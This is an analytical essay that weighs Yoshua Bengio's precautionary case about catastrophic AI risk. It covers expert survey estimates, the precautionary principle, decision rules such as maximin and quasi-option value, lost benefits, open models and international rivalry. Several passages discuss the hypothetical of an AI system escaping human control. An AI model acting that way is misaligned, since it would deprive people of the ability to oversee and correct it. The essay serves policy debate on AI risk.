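Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe should not guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because there have been millions of them. AI has never destroyed a civilisation, so there are no past cases to show whether an expert who puts the probability at 5% is good at estimating it.

Bengio accepts much of this. He trusts the 5% median "to some extent", about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and says policy cannot be based on such figures alone. He still thinks they are informative, because experts' intuitions draw on what they know. But he puts more weight on non-numerical arguments, such as asking what would happen if people built a superintelligent AI with dangerous goals. Grace adds that a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the future.

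There is good reason to distrust the precise figures. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk almost a million times lower if they were shown the odds of other rare events first. Grace replies that the effect has been found only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, at least over a year or so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that one group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. But longer forecasts can change a lot. In Grace's 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047.

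Narayanan and Kapoor's objection defeats the case for any policy that depends on the difference between 1.04% and 1%, but it weakens Bengio's first premise much less. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is negligible, and the sceptics' 0.12% is as hard to check as the worried group's 20%. It also means that nobody can show that an expensive measure is worth the money.

Other critics call this reasoning a Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because disbelief risks an infinite loss. By the same logic, any danger of extinction would justify any precaution. Bengio answers that 5% is not a tiny probability, and that the losses need not be infinite, because AI could do enormous damage well short of extinction.

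That answer is fair up to a point, but it relies on the 5% figure, which Bengio has just agreed not to trust too far. Elsewhere in the essay, he says the stakes would demand attention even if the probability were low, which is closer to Pascal's wager. In the worked example, raising the loss from 1,000 units to a million lowers the break-even probability from 1% to 0.001%, and then even the sceptics should buy the measure. Anyone who wants to avoid the wager has to limit the loss and count what the precaution costs.

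### Whose disagreement counts

A pooled estimate also depends on who is surveyed. At a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Grace's survey had a 15% response rate, so it could also overrepresent worried people, though to a lesser degree.

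Grace has a good reply. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from committed campaigners. But this also makes the 5% weaker evidence, because researchers who have barely thought about a question have little expertise on it.

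Commercial interests could bias the answers in either direction. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as adding that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. He had less to gain from hype after leaving. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at the leading companies. The company researchers have more money at stake, but they also see the newest systems first, and the interviews cannot separate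 the two explanations.

Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may know little about forecasting or about how societies respond to technology. Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe requires both kinds of knowledge. Superforecasters have a better forecasting record, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years. Nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes like this one, so it would be hard to justify leaving out any of these groups. How much weight each deserves depends on how good its arguments are.

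The Large Hadron Collider shows the problem with giving every expert's estimate equal weight. Before this particle accelerator near Geneva started up in 2008, some critics feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Suppose one physicist in a hundred had put the chance at 10% and the rest had put it at zero. The simple average would have been 0.1%, or 6.5 million expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. No experiment would be worth that, so anyone relying on the simple average would never have turned the collider on.

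Physicists had better evidence than a vote of experts. As Ord and colleagues recount, the main safety analysis offered three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it failed. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes like these, which would have got stuck in the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will otherwise last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

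This did not fully satisfy Ord and colleagues, who wanted more work on the chance of a hidden error. An earlier accelerator in the United States had run for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in its safety case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the Geneva physicists spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance of a mistake in the analysis was surely far higher. Still, the critics had to suppose that three separate arguments were all wrong.

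Sceptics about AI catastrophe have no evidence comparable to the evidence that particle colliders are safe. Stars have survived billions of years of natural particle collisions, but nature has never produced an AI more intelligent than people. LeCun argues from earlier technologies, whose failures people recovered from. The pessimists have no decisive evidence either, and Yampolskiy's comparison of permanent control to a perpetual motion machine is only an analogy. Since neither side's arguments are decisive, a policymaker has no good reason to give the worried experts zero weight. In the worked example, using the simple average, giving them a weight of one eleventh is enough to justify preparing.

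## How much precaution the argument supports

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, is one of the most quoted statements of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. Bengio's argument for preparation is very close to this principle, with loss of control of AI in place of environmental damage.

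The idea is older than the 1992 Rio Declaration. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. Under the UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature, which went further than Rio, an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand the harm it might do. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) notes that versions of the principle appear in at least 14 international documents and that their definitions are incompatible. Anyone who appeals to the principle, as Bengio does, therefore has to say which version they mean.

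### Weak and strong forms

In its weak form, the precautionary principle is only that uncertainty about a danger does not justify doing nothing about it. Sunstein calls this a truism, but a useful one, because people sometimes demand certainty before acting. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until they could be sure it was a problem.

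In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 moved toward this form by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent has to prove safety only up to some threshold, and critics often mistake this for a demand for proof beyond all doubt, which would stop almost everything. How much the principle restricts therefore depends largely on where the threshold is set.

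The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: a kind of damage, a level of evidence that an activity might cause it, and a remedy. Three of Bengio's statements fit this pattern.

| Statement | Damage | Evidence that triggers the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, 2023 | Catastrophe from superhuman AI | The scenario is plausible | Monitoring, evaluation, reporting, auditing, licensing |
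| Bengio, 2024 | Uncontrolled human-level AI | A "non-trivial" risk | Avoid the experiment everywhere |
| Security Council speech, 2026 | Harm from an unsafe system | No proof that the system is safe | No training or deployment |

Apart from licensing, the first statement needs only the weak form of the principle, while the second needs a strong form. In 2024 Bengio wrote that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it would not strictly need to learn how to control advanced AI, because everyone could "just" avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AI. He did not think this was realistic, and he did not say what level of risk counts as non-trivial. The 2026 speech is a practical demand that also relies on a strong form of the principle.

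Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By that standard, Bengio was entitled to ask for stronger measures as the incidents accumulated. But a rule that developers must prove safety applies by default to every new system, even when there is no evidence that the system is harmful.

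### What decision theory requires

Bengio claims that "scientific decision theory" leads to the precautionary principle, which is true of the principle's weak form. The standard theory weights each outcome by its probability, as in the earlier calculations of expected harm, so even an unlikely catastrophe can count heavily. But it counts benefits in the same way, with no presumption in favour of safety, so taking the risk can still be the better choice.

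Bengio might reply that nobody knows the probabilities. Decision theorists have conflicting rules for that situation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical, iron acetate, might save it. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the chemical's side effects on animals that drink the water have a value of −5.

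| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She therefore does nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Under the minimax regret rule, she works out how far each option could fall short of the best she could have done in the same circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Adding the chemical could leave her at most 5 worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing could leave her 7 worse off than adding it, so she adds it. Philosophers have defended both rules as versions of the precautionary principle, but in this case they lead to opposite choices.

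*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that can lead a person to worst-case reasoning: ambiguity aversion, which means assuming unfavourable probabilities when nobody can state them precisely, and risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes. Either attitude may be reasonable, but a government with neither is not making an arithmetic error, so decision theory alone does not establish the strong form of Bengio's argument.

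### The value of waiting

Decision theory offers a better argument for caution when a choice is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, the value of what a decision-maker can learn by delaying a choice she cannot undo. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that someone could clear for farmland. She can never get the forest back once she clears it, but if she waits, she may discover that it contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information, and she can still clear it later if it does not. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even for someone who is not averse to risk.

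Suppose that delaying an AI system costs 10 units in lost benefits, and that deploying it may cause an irreversible net loss of 400. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous and *q* the probability that the delay reveals the danger if there is one. If the developer would otherwise deploy, and will still deploy if no danger comes to light, the delay is worthwhile when

400 × *p* × *q* > 10.

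If the delay is certain to reveal the danger, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 2.5%. If it reveals the danger half the time, *p* must be above 5%. If the delay reveals nothing, *q* is zero and waiting is never worthwhile, however dangerous the system is, because the developer makes the same choice afterward and has lost 10 units. If the danger is high enough, the right decision is not to deploy at all, which is different from waiting.

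The pooling method also affects whether the combined estimate reaches a threshold. In the earlier example, one camp of experts put the risk at 0.1% and the other at 10%. The simple average of these estimates is 5.05%, just above the higher threshold. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 1.04%, which is below both thresholds.

This is the best argument for restraint that Bengio could take from decision theory, but it justifies a delay only if people expect to learn something by waiting. If Irving is right that the fundamental disputes will stay open until it is too late, *q* is low. A pause could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to make the system safer. For example, lowering the risk from 5% to 2% would save 12 units and cost 10. A four-year pause at 10 units a year would have to save more than 40. Preparation makes a delay more useful, because a government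 with trained evaluators and access to test results is more likely to find the danger while it waits.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes that a government that waits for better science on global warming avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. With AI, waiting is the precaution that avoids a possible catastrophe, but people may die in the meantime of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same may well be true of AI, where the size of the benefits is as uncertain as the size of the danger.

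### When to plan for the worst

Maximin is a poor rule in general. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, it selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. In the AI example, it would always select a delay certain to reveal the danger, even if the chance of danger were one in a million and the expected loss only 0.0004 units.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to identify the cases in which it is sensible. He imagined a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. Gardiner concluded, drawing on John Rawls's work on justice, that maximin is reasonable under four conditions:

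1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options she rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

AI comes close to meeting the first condition. Expert estimates run from effectively zero to 99%, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. Sunstein takes up the question in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% for the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years. But he thinks total ignorance is rare and regulators can often at least set upper and lower limits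 on a probability.

The fourth condition is also met if a realistic threat is one that many informed people take seriously for stated reasons. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, as the third condition requires, but the cautious option must also guarantee something better. If one country stops and another builds the same dangerous system, stopping has the same worst case as continuing, and maximin gives no reason to prefer it.

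The second condition, that people care little about the benefits they would give up, is the hardest to meet. Most people do care about what advanced AI might bring, and Bengio accepts that humanity could benefit immensely, in health and the environment among other things, if it solved the problems of control and coordination. He could reply that restraint would only postpone these benefits, but then it matters how long the delay lasts. Preparation meets the condition easily because it gives up so little, but in that case Gardiner's principle adds hardly anything. As Sunstein remarks, people need no special principle to justify paying a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe.

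Matthew Tokson (2024), a law professor, is more confident in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy, and says that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% probability to extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a majority did so only when the question named loss of control. Tokson also uses maximin to defend SB 1047, a California bill with what he calls basic safety requirements for advanced models. If only the worst case counts, it is hard to see why he doesn't ask for a ban instead. He does accept that regulation would be unjustified if the innovation it impeded was worth more than the harm it prevented, which is a cost-benefit test and more plausible than maximin.

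Sunstein is closer to Bengio than his reputation as a critic of precaution suggests. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when catastrophe is a genuine possibility, the probabilities are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he counts AI among such cases. He finds the case for them strongest when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar and caution does not require great sacrifices. He also warns that a society that spent heavily on eliminating every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left for serious dangers that are 90% likely to happen.

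### Risks on every side

Sunstein's earlier objection is that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every choice a government makes, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a rule against risky choices forbids every option. Strict controls on genetically modified crops, for example, might protect people from an unknown hazard while depriving others of cheap food. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to work only because people consider some of the risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and worry more about unfamiliar dangers than about familiar ones that kill more people.

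A halt to AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay a vaccine during the next pandemic. One reply to this objection is to apply the strong form of the precautionary principle only to catastrophes, since far fewer choices threaten one. The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the principle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the same principle that recommends it also counts against it. Evaluations and emergency plans pass easily. A unilateral halt passes only if it does not create a comparable danger, such as leaving the most capable AI to a less careful developer.

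*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) offers a different defence, which is that putting the burden of proof on companies gives them a reason to research their products' risks. If a company can sell a product until someone shows it is dangerous, the company may prefer not to know. This argument applies well to AI developers, who control most of the access to their own systems. But a government could get much of the benefit by requiring companies to test their models and publish the results, without keeping models off the market until they pass.

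### Lost benefits

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He argues that a society that plans around worst cases will miss out on the best outcomes. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, made a similar case about AI in 2019. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) argued that risk frameworks derived from the precautionary principle are poorly suited to chatbots, and that rules for specific applications would probably work better.

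Bengio agrees that a decision-maker must count the benefits, but he says breakthroughs that doubled life expectancy would not be worth much if achieving them meant risking that everyone dies or loses their freedom. He also says many of the people who want to develop AI faster stand to profit from it. That may be true, but patients waiting for a treatment also want it soon, for reasons other than profit.

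The argument is enough to justify preparation. A few days of testing before release will rarely deprive anyone of a cure. Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that governments had often imposed no regulation, and that where they had, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. These findings are evidence that mild precautions usually do little harm even when they turn out to be unnecessary, but they reveal little about the harm from a licensing system that could hold back a major technology for years.

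Bengio's comparison is also too favourable to restraint. It compares a risky path with one that has no risk, but a real delay would remove only part of the risk, and nobody knows how much. A delay that made AI only slightly safer could cause more deaths than it prevented.

### Who would control AI

The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, answered Hinton, Bengio and Russell by warning that regulation could give a few companies control of the industry. He called that the most dangerous outcome imaginable.

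LeCun has not changed his mind. In January 2026 the CFA Institute (2026) quoted him as saying that the world "cannot afford" to have AI assistants under the proprietary control of a handful of American or Chinese companies. In June he gave the keynote at the UN's Open Source Week. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript and a summary, in which LeCun argues that lobbyists are using exaggerated fears to obtain rules that would suppress open-source AI. He compared restricting access to the technology to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

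Bengio shares the worry about concentrated power, and in 2024 he thought open models, which anyone can download and modify, were probably doing more good than harm to safety. But he expected the balance to change as models improved, and wanted elected governments, not company executives, to decide when it had changed. A developer cannot repair an open model once people have copied it. He also doubts that good people's AIs would reliably defeat bad people's, because an attacker with a biological weapon can prepare in secret while the defenders still have to find a cure. He adds that training costs will leave the most advanced systems in few hands even if the models are open. He proposes putting independent scientists and representatives of the public on companies' boards, and giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code.

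These answers work for preparation, since governments can require incident reports from the largest developers and exempt small ones, which leaves open models available. They work less well for a rule that developers must prove safety before release. Developers of open models would find that rule hardest to meet, because they would have to vouch for every modification a stranger might make. The largest companies could best afford the proof, so LeCun may be right that they would be the ones left in the market, even if he is wrong about the danger. Outsiders on the boards might restrain those companies but would not create new competitors.

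### Rival states

Some people accept the danger but still oppose restraint because they fear that China would take the lead if Western countries slowed down. Bengio calls this a tragic dilemma. He believes democracies protect human rights better than autocracies do, and he worries that advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power. He replies that the harm from an uncontrolled AI would cross borders, so both sides have an interest in safety research and could even share it. Countries also have the resources to work on safety and capability at the same time.

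This is convincing for preparation, because a country that tests its models and plans for emergencies gives up little of its lead and gains something whatever its rival does. Restraint by one country is harder to defend. Suppose two countries are each developing a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%, which falls to 5% if one country stops. But if the first country to build such a system ends the race, only that system matters, and the risk is 5% whether or not one country stops. The risk rises if the country that stops was the more careful one.

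Restraint would work much better under a treaty. Bengio thinks a treaty needs a common interest, which avoiding extinction provides, and a way to verify compliance. Verification is difficult because software is easy to hide and alter. He suggests controlling the advanced chips used for training, which come from very few suppliers, and designing them to run only code that an agreed authority has approved. He concedes that this could fail if someone found a way to train powerful systems with far less computing power.
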